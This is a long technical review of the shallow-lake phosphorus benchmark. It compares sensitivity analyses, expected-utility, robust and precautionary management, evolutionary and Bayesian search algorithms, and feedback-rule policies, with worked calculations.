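Here b matters 13 times as much as q. The results differ largely because Hadjimichael and colleagues looked at whether the policy kept the lake below its critical level, while Kwakkel looked at how much phosphorus the lake contained at the end. Once a lake has tipped, recycling is close to its maximum for any q, and b determines where the phosphorus level settles. With a total inflow of 0.08, a tipped lake with b = 0.2 settles at 5.2 if q is 2 and at 5.4 if q is 4.5. Lowering b to 0.1 roughly doubles the level. Ranking the parameters by final phosphorus would therefore underestimate how much q matters for preventing collapse.

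The low score for policy is also misleading. Each random policy consists of 100 emissions drawn between 0 and 0.1, so all four average close to 0.05 a year and add similar amounts of phosphorus to the lake. The score is low because these four policies hardly differ, and comparing heavy with light emissions would probably give a much higher score. The discount factor can't affect phosphorus, so its score of 0.003 must be noise. The standard deviation of inflow has the same score, which is therefore no evidence of an effect.

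For scenario discovery, Kwakkel searched for the minority of runs in which phosphorus stayed below 1. He would normally have looked for runs with high pollution, but so many ended that way that PRIM would have been of little use.

His Sobol analysis is harder to reconcile with the boundary. It uses a policy with no emissions, so the lakes that tip should be the unwinnable ones. The published total-order indices are 1.005 for b, 0.047 for the standard deviation of inflow, 0.019 for mean inflow, 0.00002 for the discount factor and 0.000002 for q. According to these figures, q has no effect. But with no emissions, the share of lakes that tip falls from 67 per cent at q = 2 to 6 per cent at q = 4.5, so q must affect the phosphorus level.

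The rows may be mislabelled. The code's names for the parameters, in alphabetical order, are b, delta, mean, q and stdev. If the indices are in that order, the 0.047 is for q, and the two values near zero are for the discount factor and the standard deviation, as one would expect. Even 0.047 seems low for lakes without emissions, so anyone relying on the table should rerun the analysis.

Analysts usually search for policies first and then look for the scenarios in which those policies fail. On the lake, they can use the formula for M to identify the hopeless scenarios before proposing any policy. *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty* (2021) offers a more general way to find vulnerable scenarios before generating policies, and demonstrates it on the lake. Such a method would be more useful for most larger models than for the lake, because they have no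 formula like the one for M.

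## Expected utility, precaution and robustness compared

A town that doesn't know where its lake tips can maximise expected utility, look for a robust policy, or follow a precautionary rule and stay far from any level that might be dangerous. The best-known comparisons on the lake went against expected utility, but part of that result comes from how the researchers set up the tests. (Figures without a named source are again the author's own calculations.)

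### A rational manager who keeps losing the lake

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock (2002) studied a manager who learns from data and maximises expected utility, yet still causes the lake to collapse repeatedly. Their paper, *Uncertainty and the management of multi-state ecosystems*, appeared in *Ecology* in 2003.

Their lake recycles phosphorus only above a critical level. The manager does not know this and weighs two simpler models. In one, recycling never happens, and in the other it always does, according to Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*. Each year the manager goes through three steps:

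1. Choose the emission with the highest expected welfare, weighting the two models by their current probabilities.
2. Observe the new phosphorus level.
3. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the model that predicted the level better.

Bond and Loomis rebuilt this lake with parameters close to the original ones. In their version, next year's phosphorus level is

P(t+1) = 0.1·P(t) + 0.02 + l(t) + ε(t), plus 0.2 if the lake is recycling

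where l is the emission and ε is a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.14. Yearly welfare is 1.5·l − P², and the discount factor is 0.99. The scale differs from that of the benchmark lake.

With these numbers, the recommended target level is 0.68 under both simple models. A manager who believes recycling occurs emits 0.2 less to reach it. The table shows what happens to a lake with a true critical level of 0.7 when there is a single shock of 0.1 in year 1.

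| Year | Phosphorus level | Probability the manager gives to "always recycles" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.76 | 80% |
| 9 | just under 0.70 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 92% |
| 13 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 17 | 0.68 | 1% |

The shock starts recycling, and the manager takes several years to believe it. The manager then cuts emissions far enough for recycling to stop, but treats each later year without recycling as evidence that the lake never recycles. Emissions therefore rise again, and by year 17 the lake is back where it started. A shock of little more than 0.02 is then enough to restart recycling, and shocks that large come in about 45 per cent of years.

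The manager fails because neither model contains a threshold, and neither does any weighted average of the two. In both models, 0.69 and 0.71 are almost equally good. The manager also draws the wrong lesson from clean years, which show only that the lake doesn't recycle at its present level.

Expected utility does much better when one of the models is right. Bond and Loomis's manager, who knows that the threshold is at 0.7, aims for 0.51 and crosses the threshold in about 9 per cent of years. The manager accepts these crossings because this lake recovers easily, keeping only a tenth of its phosphorus from one year to the next. The benchmark's irreversible lake would not recover from a collapse.

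### Learning where the threshold is

Bond and Loomis then made the threshold itself uncertain, at either 0.2 or 0.7. When the two values are equally likely and the phosphorus level lies between them, the manager emits less than a manager who is certain of either value. Maximizing expected utility produces this caution without a separate precautionary principle.

They also compared two ways of learning. A passive learner updates the probabilities each year but ignores future learning when choosing an emission. An active learner takes future learning into account, and may emit more or less than seems best today to find the threshold sooner. The gains from experimenting were small. In 1,000 simulations for each threshold, the active learner did better than the passive one in 89 per cent of runs when the threshold was high, but in only 45 per cent when it was low. Average welfare did not differ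 significantly in either case.

Carpenter was more pessimistic about learning in *Can We Predict Thresholds Without Crossing Them?*, a draft chapter for a 2003 book. The simulated manager there knows the correct equations for phosphorus in the water and the mud, and re-estimates the unknown parameters every year. Carpenter ran five simple strategies 1,000 times each:

| Strategy | Rule | Chance of collapse |
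|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | raise the load by 10% if the water is clean enough, otherwise cut it by 10% | 69% |
| Passive | keep the load fixed | 23% |
| Precautionary | keep the load fixed, but cut it to a quarter after a warning sign | 5% |
| Experimental | pick the load at random from ten levels | 70% |
| Experimental with precaution | experiment, but cut the load to a quarter after a warning sign | 56% |

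The two warning signs are a load more than one standard deviation above the forecast and an estimate that recycling supplies more than 1 per cent of the phosphorus in the water. They usually give only a year's notice, so the precautionary rule depends on cutting pollution by three quarters within a year, which Carpenter considered unrealistic for farm runoff.

Experiments improved the manager's estimates, but almost entirely because they tipped the lake into its polluted state. Under precaution, the lake stayed clean but the manager learned almost nothing. Carpenter worried that such a manager could not justify the policy to people who wanted to pollute more, and would resort to trial and error. The chapter recommends learning from other lakes, and suggests that where there are many similar ones, it may be worth sacrificing a few to experiments.

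Some of this pessimism comes from how steeply recycling rises with phosphorus in the model, where Carpenter set the recycling exponent to 8. When phosphorus is at half the level that produces half-maximum recycling, this lake recycles at 0.4 per cent of the maximum rate, which is very hard to detect. With an exponent of 2, it would recycle at 20 per cent of the maximum rate, and the manager would have much more to learn from before reaching the threshold. The chapter also leaves out the cost of the cuts, so its collapse rates show which strategy is safest but not which is best.

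### When a robust strategy is preferable

Lempert and Collins represented uncertainty about the threshold with a set of alternative probability distributions and tested three kinds of robust strategy. The first gives up some of the best achievable performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, the second meets minimum standards over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three led to similar choices. Students repeat a version of this analysis in *Lab 4* (2025), an exercise for the course ENGS 199.20.

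Here is an invented example of how the approaches differ. A town's lake can absorb yearly emissions of either 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 without tipping. Every 0.01 of emissions earns 10 points, and tipping the lake loses 50 points. An optimistic expert gives the three capacities probabilities of 2, 8 and 90 per cent, while a pessimistic expert gives them 10, 60 and 30 per cent. Regret is the number of points by which a choice falls short of the best choice under the same expert's probabilities.

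| Emission | Expected points, optimist | Expected points, pessimist | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 19 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 25 | −5 | 20 |

A town that trusts the optimist emits 0.03, while a strictly precautionary town emits 0.01 because no higher emission is certain to be safe. An emission of 0.02 has the smallest regret and is the only choice that earns at least 12 points whichever expert is right. Compared with 0.03, it earns 6 points less if the optimist is right and 20 more if the pessimist is.

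Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. Both conditions matter in the example. If everyone could rule out the pessimist's view, 0.03 would be the best choice. If the town could choose only between 0.01 and 0.03, each would have a largest regret of 15, so comparing their largest regrets would not favor either.

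They also argued that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. A strict precautionary rule against all risk would forbid any emissions into the benchmark lake, because natural inflow there has no upper limit and so every emission carries some risk. With robust methods, the town must instead state how much risk it will accept.

### A compromise plan that almost never fails

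Singh and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison, using three kinds of plan. The first maximised welfare and ignored uncertainty. The second maximised expected welfare under one baseline distribution of natural inflow. The third came from a search that pursued all five of their objectives under the same baseline and produced 399 plans with different trade-offs. From these they chose, as a compromise, the plan whose worst score across the objectives was highest.

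All plans were then tested on 10,000 random inflow series from the baseline. The plan made without accounting for uncertainty kept the lake below the critical level only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the expected-utility plan and 99 to 100 per cent for the 399 trade-off plans.

The next test added eight other inflow distributions, for a total of 90,000 series. The expected-utility plan failed to protect the lake in all 30,000 series with a mean inflow of 0.03, always before year 20. The compromise plan failed in two of the 90,000 series, both after year 40 and both from the distribution with the highest mean and widest spread. These two failures are further evidence that the "standard deviations" in the paper's table are variances. If they were standard deviations, the plan would have failed in either all or none of the 10,000 series from that distribution.

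Calculated from the published ranges, the compromise plan's expected welfare under the baseline was only about 63 per cent of the expected-utility plan's. Although the compromise plan was robust, the plans closest to it had medium or low robustness, so a town couldn't assume that a slightly altered version would be as safe.

### What the 11 and 98 per cent measure

The 11 per cent seems to come from leaving out natural inflow altogether, rather than from ignoring its variation. Under the welfare formula that Singh and colleagues used, the best plan with no natural inflow emits 0.045 a year and holds the lake at about 0.195. A natural inflow of 0.02 raises the total to 0.065, well above the 0.046 that the lake can take. With that inflow, if the town emits 0.07 a year for the first five years to reach its target sooner, the lake crosses the study's critical level of 0.5 in year 12, which gives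 a reliability of 11 per cent.

A plan that allowed for a steady inflow of 0.02 would emit only 0.025 a year. Normal variation in inflow would then move the phosphorus level by about 0.005, while the unstable equilibrium would be 0.08 away. The paper supports this reading because it sets the baseline's mean inflow at half the average inflow under the single-objective plan, and half of 0.045 is close to 0.02.

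The expected-utility plan had an average reliability of 98 per cent. Singh and colleagues required at least 99 per cent in each series, and the plan met this in none of the 10,000 baseline series, so every series had at least two bad years out of 100. Given the 98 per cent average, practically every series must have had about two.

Heavy emissions at the end of the century would have this effect. If the lake is at 0.195 after 95 years and the town emits 0.1 in each of the last five, the level rises to 0.27, 0.34, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.63, which is above 0.5 in exactly the last two years. The plan's failure at baseline therefore probably results from the model ending at year 100 and has little to do with uncertainty.

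The baseline result depends on the 99 per cent standard. Under a 98 per cent standard, the expected-utility plan's robustness score would have been near 100 per cent instead of zero. The choice of standard makes no difference in the 30,000 series with high inflow, because a lake lost before year 20 fails any reasonable requirement. The results also depend on the economic standard, which Singh and colleagues set at half or more of the expected-utility plan's welfare. If they had required two thirds, the compromise plan would have failed even at baseline.

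### Giving expected utility all nine distributions

The expected-utility plan was the best one for a single inflow distribution, but Singh and colleagues tested it on nine. A fairer test would give the planner all nine from the start. The table does this for two constant emission levels, using steady inflows at the three means and the paper's welfare formula. The lower level represents a cautious plan like the compromise.

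| Mean natural inflow | Welfare from emitting 0.025 | Welfare from emitting 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 0.03 | about −5 | 0.16 |
| Average with equal weights | −1.4 | 0.21 |

With equal weights, expected utility favours the cautious plan by a wide margin. It still does unless the probability of the highest inflow is below about 2.5 per cent. The experts could accept this without agreeing on one distribution, as long as they agreed that a mean inflow of 0.03 is at least that likely.

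Singh and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the utility-based framing of the problem. The calculation above supports the narrower conclusion that maximising expected utility with a single distribution is dangerous when others are plausible. Their robustness score also uses probabilities in a sense, because it includes 10,000 series from each distribution and so gives each a weight of one ninth. Maximising this score is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

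### What learning would change

Every plan in the study is fixed for a century, which Singh and colleagues list among its limitations. This matters a great deal because the town could learn the mean inflow very quickly. It knows b, q and its own emissions, so it can work out each year's natural inflow from the change in the phosphorus level. The middle standard deviation among the nine distributions is about 0.0018. Means of 0.02 and 0.03 are therefore more than five standard deviations apart, and a few years of readings would be enough to tell them apart.

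Suppose the town emits 0.025 for five years and the mean inflow is 0.03. The lake's pollution level is then only 0.15, and it will stay below 0.2 for good if the town cuts its emissions to 0.015. If the mean inflow is 0.02 instead, the town keeps emitting 0.025 and loses nothing. A single review after five years would therefore avoid most of the welfare loss from the compromise plan.

This works because the inflow is visible while the lake is still clean. Carpenter's manager had to learn about recycling, which was barely visible until the lake was close to tipping. Precaution is worth more there because waiting for information doesn't help much.

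### How the two sides answer each other

*Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (Pannell Discussions, 2012) defends expected utility, arguing that an unknown threshold is an ordinary problem for decision theory. In its account, a manager who is unsure where a sharp threshold lies can describe its location with a subjective probability distribution. The chance of a bad outcome then rises smoothly with pollution, and the manager can weight outcomes by their probabilities as usual. A reader commented under the post that people who think a threshold changes the nature of the decision have misspecified a dynamic problem, in which the effects of actions build up over time.

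This answers much of Singh and colleagues' case, since a prior over all nine distributions does lead to caution. It is a weaker answer to Peterson and colleagues, whose manager also had a prior and updated it correctly, but had not thought of the right model. A wider prior helps only if it includes the dangerous possibility. Robustness tests have the same weakness, because a policy that passes in every scenario tested may still fail in one that nobody thought to include.

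Supporters of robustness reply that agreeing on a prior is often the hard part. The table of nine distributions is an easy case, because almost any weights give the same answer. When the choice depends on the weights, an average hides the disagreement that the parties need to discuss. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, extend this argument to disputes over what the problem is, using the lake as their example. They argue that the usual tools of risk and policy analysis suit such debates poorly, because those tools compare choices within a single framing.

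In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (2012), McInerney, Lempert and Keller took an intermediate position, defining robustness as accepting slightly lower expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. They tested two rules from finance that still use probabilities but give bad outcomes extra weight. In their climate model, the more robust strategies cut emissions more heavily in the near term, and reducing uncertainty was worth more under these rules than under expected utility.

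Part of the case for the robust approach rests on how people make decisions, which simulations can't test. Singh and colleagues expect that seeing the trade-offs will help groups with different aims reach better decisions, but they say they know of no formal study of judgment and decision making that tests this.

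## Searching for a fixed schedule of emissions

The 399 trade-off plans that Singh and colleagues tested came from Borg, an evolutionary algorithm. Each of those plans had only 20 emissions to choose, whereas the version that became a benchmark for search methods has 100, one for each year. (Figures without a named source are again the author's own calculations, for the standard lake with a steady natural inflow of 0.02 unless stated otherwise.)

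### Why 100 emissions are hard to choose

If the town could choose from only ten emission levels each year, there would be 10^100 possible schedules. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to use the results of earlier tries to choose which schedules to try next.

Most searches start with random schedules, nearly all of which are disastrous for this lake. Emissions drawn evenly between 0 and 0.1 average about 0.05, almost twice what the lake can take, and the average of 100 such draws hardly ever falls below 0.04. A town that emits 0.05 every year pushes the lake past its critical level in year 16. *Diagnostic benchmarking of many-objective evolutionary algorithms for real-world problems* (Zatarain Salazar, Hadka and colleagues, 2024) required a reliability above 85 per cent, which almost no random schedule reaches.

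Once the lake has tipped, raising the remaining emissions still increases the benefit and has little effect on reliability or peak phosphorus. The search therefore tends to set late emissions high before it has corrected the early ones, and then has to lower the late emissions again.

Discounting also reduces the effect of late emissions on the benefit score. An evolutionary search tends to settle the most influential variables first, while the others drift and good values for them can disappear from the population by chance. Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, following work from 1998, call this domino convergence and consider it one of the lake problem's two main difficulties.

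The threshold also complicates the search. Raising a constant emission from 0.026 to 0.030 increases the benefit from 0.45 to 0.52 but cuts reliability from 100 to 53 per cent. Random inflows add noise to the scores.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works on the lake

One way to map the trade-offs is to give each objective a weight, find the single best schedule, then change the weights and search again. Singh and colleagues consider this arguably infeasible with three or more objectives. If the weights go up in steps of a tenth, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 286 for four, and each needs its own search.

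An evolutionary algorithm looks for the whole range of compromises in one run:

1. **Population.** It creates a set of random schedules, perhaps 100 of them.
2. **Simulation.** It runs each schedule through the lake model and calculates its benefit, peak phosphorus, reliability and inertia.
3. **Dominance check.** One schedule dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If there is a minimum reliability, a schedule that meets it normally beats one that doesn't.
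4. **Archive.** Many algorithms keep a separate list of the schedules that nothing found so far dominates. A new schedule enters if it qualifies, and any schedules it dominates leave.
5. **Variation.** The algorithm picks parents, favouring the better schedules, and combines them into new ones. It also makes random changes, called mutations. The new schedules go back to step 2.

Variation is the hardest step to get right in the lake problem. Suppose a schedule emits 0.026 every year, and a mutation replaces one year's emission with a random value between 0 and 0.1. The new value is higher than the old one 74 per cent of the time. In 60 per cent of cases, the mutation creates a cut of at least 0.02, either that year or the next, which lowers the inertia score.

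Mutations like this are also a poor way to improve a schedule that emits 0.030 every year, because it needs small cuts in many years at once. A method called differential evolution can make these cuts by adding some or all of the difference between two schedules to a third. If one schedule emits 0.004 less than another in every year, adding the full difference to the 0.030 schedule lowers it to 0.026 in every year.

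### What Borg adds

The best way to vary schedules may change during a search, so Borg uses six methods and shifts effort between them. In *Diagnostic assessment of the borg MOEA for many-objective product family design problems*, Hadka, Reed and Simpson (2012) call this shifting a key feature of the algorithm. Five of the methods, including differential evolution, combine parent schedules in different ways and then apply a small mutation. The sixth replaces values at random.

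Borg counts how many schedules in the archive came from each method. If method i produced C_i of them, Borg uses it next with probability

(C_i + 1) / Σ_j (C_j + 1)

With 94 schedules in the archive, a method that produced 49 of them gets half the new trials. A method that produced none still gets 1 per cent, so it can come back into use if it starts to work later.

The archive rounds scores to a set precision and keeps at most one schedule for each combination of rounded scores. In VictoriaLynn's settings, the step for reliability is 0.0001, which is one year in one realization if a test has 100 realizations of 100 years. The typical sampling error in reliability is much larger, about 0.02, so if each schedule faces new inflows, the archive can treat schedules as different when their scores differ only by chance.

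Borg also restarts when the archive stops gaining schedules in new steps. It refills the population with archived schedules and mutated copies of them, and adjusts the population's size to suit the archive. This restores variety that the population has lost, which helps counter the drift in late emissions.

### Scoring the search itself

Comparing searches requires a score for a whole set of policies, and the most common one is hypervolume. With two objectives it is an area. Take three constant policies:

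| Emission each year | Discounted benefit | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.100 | 1.73 | 0.07 |

Plot benefit along one axis and reliability along the other. Each policy covers the rectangle between its own point and a reference point, here zero on both axes. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once:

1.73 × 0.07 + 0.52 × (0.53 − 0.07) + 0.45 × (1.00 − 0.53) = 0.57

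With four objectives the calculation is the same in four dimensions. A larger hypervolume means better policies, a wider range of them, or both.

The hypervolume doesn't measure whether anyone would want a policy. Adding a constant emission of 0.05, which ruins the lake in year 16, increases the hypervolume by about 0.03. This policy has a benefit of 0.87 and a reliability of 0.16. A schedule that emits 0.026 for 90 years and 0.1 for the last ten keeps the lake below the critical level for 95 years, with a benefit of 0.49 and a reliability of 0.95, but adding it increases the hypervolume by only about 0.02. Requiring a minimum reliability avoids this problem by excluding the first policy.

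Zatarain Salazar and colleagues used two other measures alongside hypervolume. Both compare a search's policies with a reference set, which combines the best policies from every run of every algorithm because nobody knows the true optimum. Generational distance measures how far the search's policies are from the reference set. The ε-indicator measures how much they would have to improve to match or beat every policy in that set.

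Suppose the three policies in the table are the reference set and a search finds only the first. The search's generational distance is zero, the best possible value. But its ε-indicator is 1.28 if the scores are left unscaled, because the first policy's benefit is 1.28 lower than the third's. Generational distance can show that a search failed completely, but the ε-indicator is needed to detect gaps in the range of choices.

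### The comparison that made Borg's case

Ward and colleagues ran six algorithms on the lake in 2015: Borg, MOEA/D, ε-MOEA, NSGA-II, ε-NSGA-II and GDE3. They judged them on four qualities from a framework that Hadka and Reed (2012), in *Diagnostic assessment of search controls and failure modes in many-objective evolutionary optimization*, had introduced:

- effectiveness, the quality of the policies found
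- efficiency, the number of trials needed
- reliability, how consistently the algorithm succeeds from different random starts (unrelated to the lake's reliability score)
- controllability, how little the results depend on the algorithm's settings.

Every algorithm has settings, such as population size and mutation rate, and a comparison that tests only one combination for each could favour the algorithm whose settings happened to suit the problem. The framework therefore samples each algorithm's full range of settings with a Latin hypercube, which lake studies also use to sample scenarios, and repeats the search from many random starts.

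Ward and colleagues concluded that only Borg could perform well on the lake problem. A year earlier, *Confronting Decision Cliffs* (Ward, Singh and colleagues, 2014) had argued that the problem was a useful benchmark because many modern algorithms failed on it.

Zatarain Salazar and colleagues also reported that a modest change in the statistics of the natural inflow drastically altered which settings worked for many of the algorithms that don't adapt during the search. In many cases, the settings that had worked stopped working altogether. A user who tuned such an algorithm for one inflow distribution might have to tune it again for another, which is a serious drawback when the distribution is in dispute.

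### The 2024 retest

Zatarain Salazar and colleagues repeated the exercise with five algorithms, including two that Ward and colleagues had not tested, NSGA-III and RVEA. They sampled 500 settings for each algorithm and ran each setting from 50 random starts. Each run had 100,000 trials, for a total of 12.5 billion on the lake problem alone.

| Algorithm | How it keeps a range of policies | Share of reference set | Progress in hypervolume |
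|---|---|---|---|
| Borg | archive with set precision | 45% | high after 15,000 to 20,000 trials with default settings |
| MOEA/D | splits the problem into many single-objective ones | 30% | little until after 50,000 trials with default settings |
| NSGA-II | favours policies in sparse regions | 22% | slow, and sensitive to settings |
| NSGA-III | spreads policies along reference directions | small | as fast as Borg with default settings, and steadier early on |
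| RVEA | reference directions, with a penalty for straying from them | small | slower and worse than Borg and NSGA-III |

Borg again performed best overall and on the ε-indicator, although no algorithm could reliably exceed 80 per cent of the best ε-indicator value. But Borg was no longer the only good choice, because NSGA-III could reach a high hypervolume about as quickly with default settings, which most users keep.

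NSGA-III has a small share of the reference set despite its high hypervolume, probably because near misses do not count towards that share. With steps as fine as 0.0001, a search can come very close to the best policies everywhere and lose almost no hypervolume, yet contribute none of those policies to the set. MOEA/D shows the opposite pattern. Its 30 per cent share comes from pooling runs over all 500 settings, and a single run could easily miss those policies.

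Across the sampled settings, Borg's results improved and varied less after about 20,000 trials. The example command in VictoriaLynn's instructions stops at 10,000, so anyone who copies it may end the search too early.

Hadka and Reed, who created Borg, worked on the 2024 study, and Reed also worked on the 2015 one. The 2024 team also included Kalyanmoy Deb, who helped create Borg's main rivals, NSGA-II and NSGA-III.

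### Searching with 120 trials

A search with tens of thousands of trials is practical only because the lake model is fast. Bayesian optimisation is designed for slow models and costly experiments. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far. This statistical model predicts the score of any untried schedule, with a margin of error, and the search uses both to choose the next trial.

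*Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design*, from November 2026, applies this to a simplified lake. The search still chooses 100 yearly emissions but has only two objectives, discounted benefit and the highest yearly average of phosphorus. Every schedule faces the same 100 inflow series, so the scores have no noise.

The paper tests whether it helps to model the steps that lead to a score. The standard approach fits one Gaussian process to each objective. The composite approach models the highest average phosphorus level in each of 20 five-year periods and takes the largest of the 20 predictions. This keeps information that the final score leaves out. A peak of 0.5 could come from any of the 20 periods, and knowing which one makes it easier to choose which emissions to cut.

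Each search had 20 starting trials and 100 more that it chose itself. The paper compared the two approaches under two search rules, with ten paired runs for each:

- Sp-STCH combines the objectives using five fixed weightings and spends 20 trials on each. Composite modelling increased its final hypervolume by 8.7 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7.
- MORBO searches several small regions, which grow after successes and shrink after failures. Composite modelling increased its final hypervolume by 4.1 per cent, with a standard error of 1.5.

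These gains are relative to the standard approach with the same rule. The paper includes no runs of Borg or any other evolutionary algorithm, and its version of the lake problem omits the reliability and inertia objectives, so the 120 trials can't be compared with the 15,000 to 20,000 that Borg needed.

The gains also don't show whether either approach found a way to keep the lake clean. Natural inflow averages about 0.03 in this version, so the town can sustainably emit only 0.016. The starting schedules average about 0.05, so all 20 almost certainly tip the lake into a polluted state, and part of the gain could come from finding better schedules that still leave it polluted.

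Both approaches fit a Gaussian process to the discounted benefit, which is a known weighted sum of the 100 emissions. Calculating the benefit directly would be an easy improvement, leaving only the phosphorus to learn.

*Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, also from 2026, uses the lake to test whether AI can help turn a written description into a formal problem. It doesn't compare search methods.

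### Is the lake hard, or the list of 100 numbers?

The lake's threshold makes the search harder, and so does phosphorus recycling, which prolongs the effect of each emission. In a lake held at a phosphorus level of 0.2, 95 per cent of any extra phosphorus remains after one year and about 60 per cent after ten, so every emission limits what the town can safely emit for a decade or more. Without recycling, 58 per cent would remain after one year and less than 1 per cent after ten. Each emission would then affect only the next few years, and the search could adjust different parts of the schedule almost independently.

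But most of the difficulty comes from describing the policy as 100 separate numbers. The search can instead choose one number, a target phosphorus level, an idea suggested by the economists' version of the problem. The town then works out in advance, from the average inflow, which emissions will bring the lake to the target and hold it there, so the policy is still a fixed schedule.

With a target of 0.2, the town emits 0.1 in the first year, 0.096 in the second and about 0.0255 in every later year. This schedule has a benefit of 0.50 and a reliability of 100 per cent, so it has a higher benefit than a constant 0.026 with no loss of reliability. Under the reference inflow that Bartholomew and Kwakkel used, chance variation is again far too small to tip the lake. Trying 50 targets between 0.01 and 0.5 would find this schedule, and the threshold would be easy to see in the results.

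The short description can't represent every compromise. Its schedules always include a sharp cut after the second year, which a town that cares about inertia might not accept, and they can't take advantage of the end of the simulation. A search over 100 numbers can find schedules that do better on both points, although gains from the final years have no value to a real town.

The comparisons by Ward and colleagues and Zatarain Salazar and colleagues are therefore best read as tests of how algorithms handle many linked variables near a threshold. They are good evidence for using Borg on a problem with 100 separate decisions, but weaker evidence that managing a lake requires such an algorithm, since a better description of the policy can remove most of the variables before the search begins. Quinn and colleagues did this with feedback rules, which are described by five numbers in Kwakkel's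 replication.

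## Rules that respond to the state of the lake

Under a feedback rule, the town measures the phosphorus in the lake each year, looks up that level in the rule, and emits the amount the rule gives. (Figures without a named source are again the author's own calculations, for the standard lake with a steady natural inflow of 0.02 unless stated otherwise.)

### From 100 emissions to five parameters

Direct policy search takes a family of functions with adjustable parameters, simulates the lake under one parameter setting, scores the result and tries another setting. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) traces the method to papers by Williams in 1992 and Rosenstein and Barto in 2001. Water engineers also call it parameterisation-simulation-optimisation and have mostly used it to decide how much water to release from dams.

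In Kwakkel's replication of the study by Quinn and colleagues, the rule is

a = w·|(X − c₁)/r₁|³ + (1 − w)·|(X − c₂)/r₂|³

The town then raises any result below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers any result above 0.1 to 0.1. Each of the two terms is a radial basis function, so its value depends only on the distance between X and a centre, c. The radius r sets how fast the function grows with that distance, and the weight w divides the influence between the two functions.

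The EMA Workbench code sets both centres to 0.25 and both radii to 0.5 by default. The two functions are then identical, so the weight makes no difference. At a phosphorus level of 0.1, the distance from the centre is 0.15. Dividing by the radius gives 0.3, and cubing that gives an emission of 0.027.

| Phosphorus level | Distance from centre | Result of the formula | Emission |
|---|---|---|---|
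| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

A town that follows this rule emits 0.1 into a clean lake in the first year, which raises the lake's pollution level to 0.12. The town then cuts emissions sharply, and the level settles at 0.122 with emissions of about 0.017 a year.

In Kwakkel's search, each rule has two centres between −2 and 2, two radii between 0 and 2, and a weight with ten possible values. If each of these five parameters could take only ten values, there would be 100,000 possible rules, which is also the maximum number of trials in the search. Counted the same way, there are 10^100 possible yearly schedules.

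Dynamic programming works backwards from the last year to find the best action at every phosphorus level, and could in principle produce a better rule than any the formula can express. It suits a single objective that is a sum of yearly terms, such as discounted benefit. Inertia depends on last year's emission as well as on the lake, so the calculation would have to track both. Peak phosphorus is harder still, because it averages over all realizations before taking the highest year and can't be split into yearly terms. Direct policy search only needs to simulate each rule and calculate its scores, so it can use all four objectives unchanged.

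### What the town gains by watching the lake

Moving both centres from 0.25 to 0.35 makes the rule less cautious. The town emits 0.1 in the first year, 0.097 in the second and about 0.026 from then on, and the lake settles at 0.20. The emissions are almost the same as in the earlier fixed schedule with a target of 0.2, and the benefit is also 0.50. The rule and the schedule give different results when natural inflow isn't what the town expected. In the next table, the fixed schedule repeats the emissions that the rule produces at an inflow of 0.02.

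| Natural inflow | Emission under the rule, once settled | Lake under the rule | Lake under the fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.035 | settles at 0.19 | settles at 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.026 | settles at 0.20 | settles at 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.016 | settles at 0.22 | crosses the critical level in year 21 |

The town doesn't have to estimate the average inflow, or even know that it is uncertain. Higher inflow puts more phosphorus in the lake, and the rule responds to the amount of phosphorus. It responds in the same way if the removal rate is lower than expected. At b = 0.40, emissions settle at 0.022 and the lake stays clean.

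Feedback also makes extra phosphorus fade faster. Under the rule, the town emits less when the lake holds more phosphorus, so near a level of 0.2, only 43 per cent of the excess remains after one year and 8 per cent after three. Under a schedule, 95 per cent remains after one year. The faster recovery protects the lake from chance variation. If natural inflow varied as widely as in Kwakkel's search, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the phosphorus level would typically stray about 0.011 from its resting point under the rule. Under the schedule it would stray about three times as far, and the unstable equilibrium is only 0.07 from the resting point.

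But the town still has to choose a rule that is cautious enough. At b = 0.35, the rule with centres at 0.35 cuts emissions too late and loses the lake within 50 years, while the rule with centres at 0.25 holds it at about 0.14. If b is really 0.42, the town gives up a good deal of benefit by choosing the cautious rule, which yields only 0.32.

### How much better rules score

Quinn and colleagues compared feedback rules with fixed schedules in 2017. They reported that the rules gave better and more robust trade-offs between the objectives and greatly reduced the complexity of the computation.

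Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured the gain in robustness using a lake modelled on that of Quinn and colleagues. They searched for policies of both kinds in the reference scenario, tested them in their 10,000 scenarios, and combined the robustness scores for the four objectives into a hypervolume. The hypervolume was 0.153 for the yearly rules and 0.044 for the fixed schedules. The rules' hypervolume was also more than three times that of the schedules with two other search methods.

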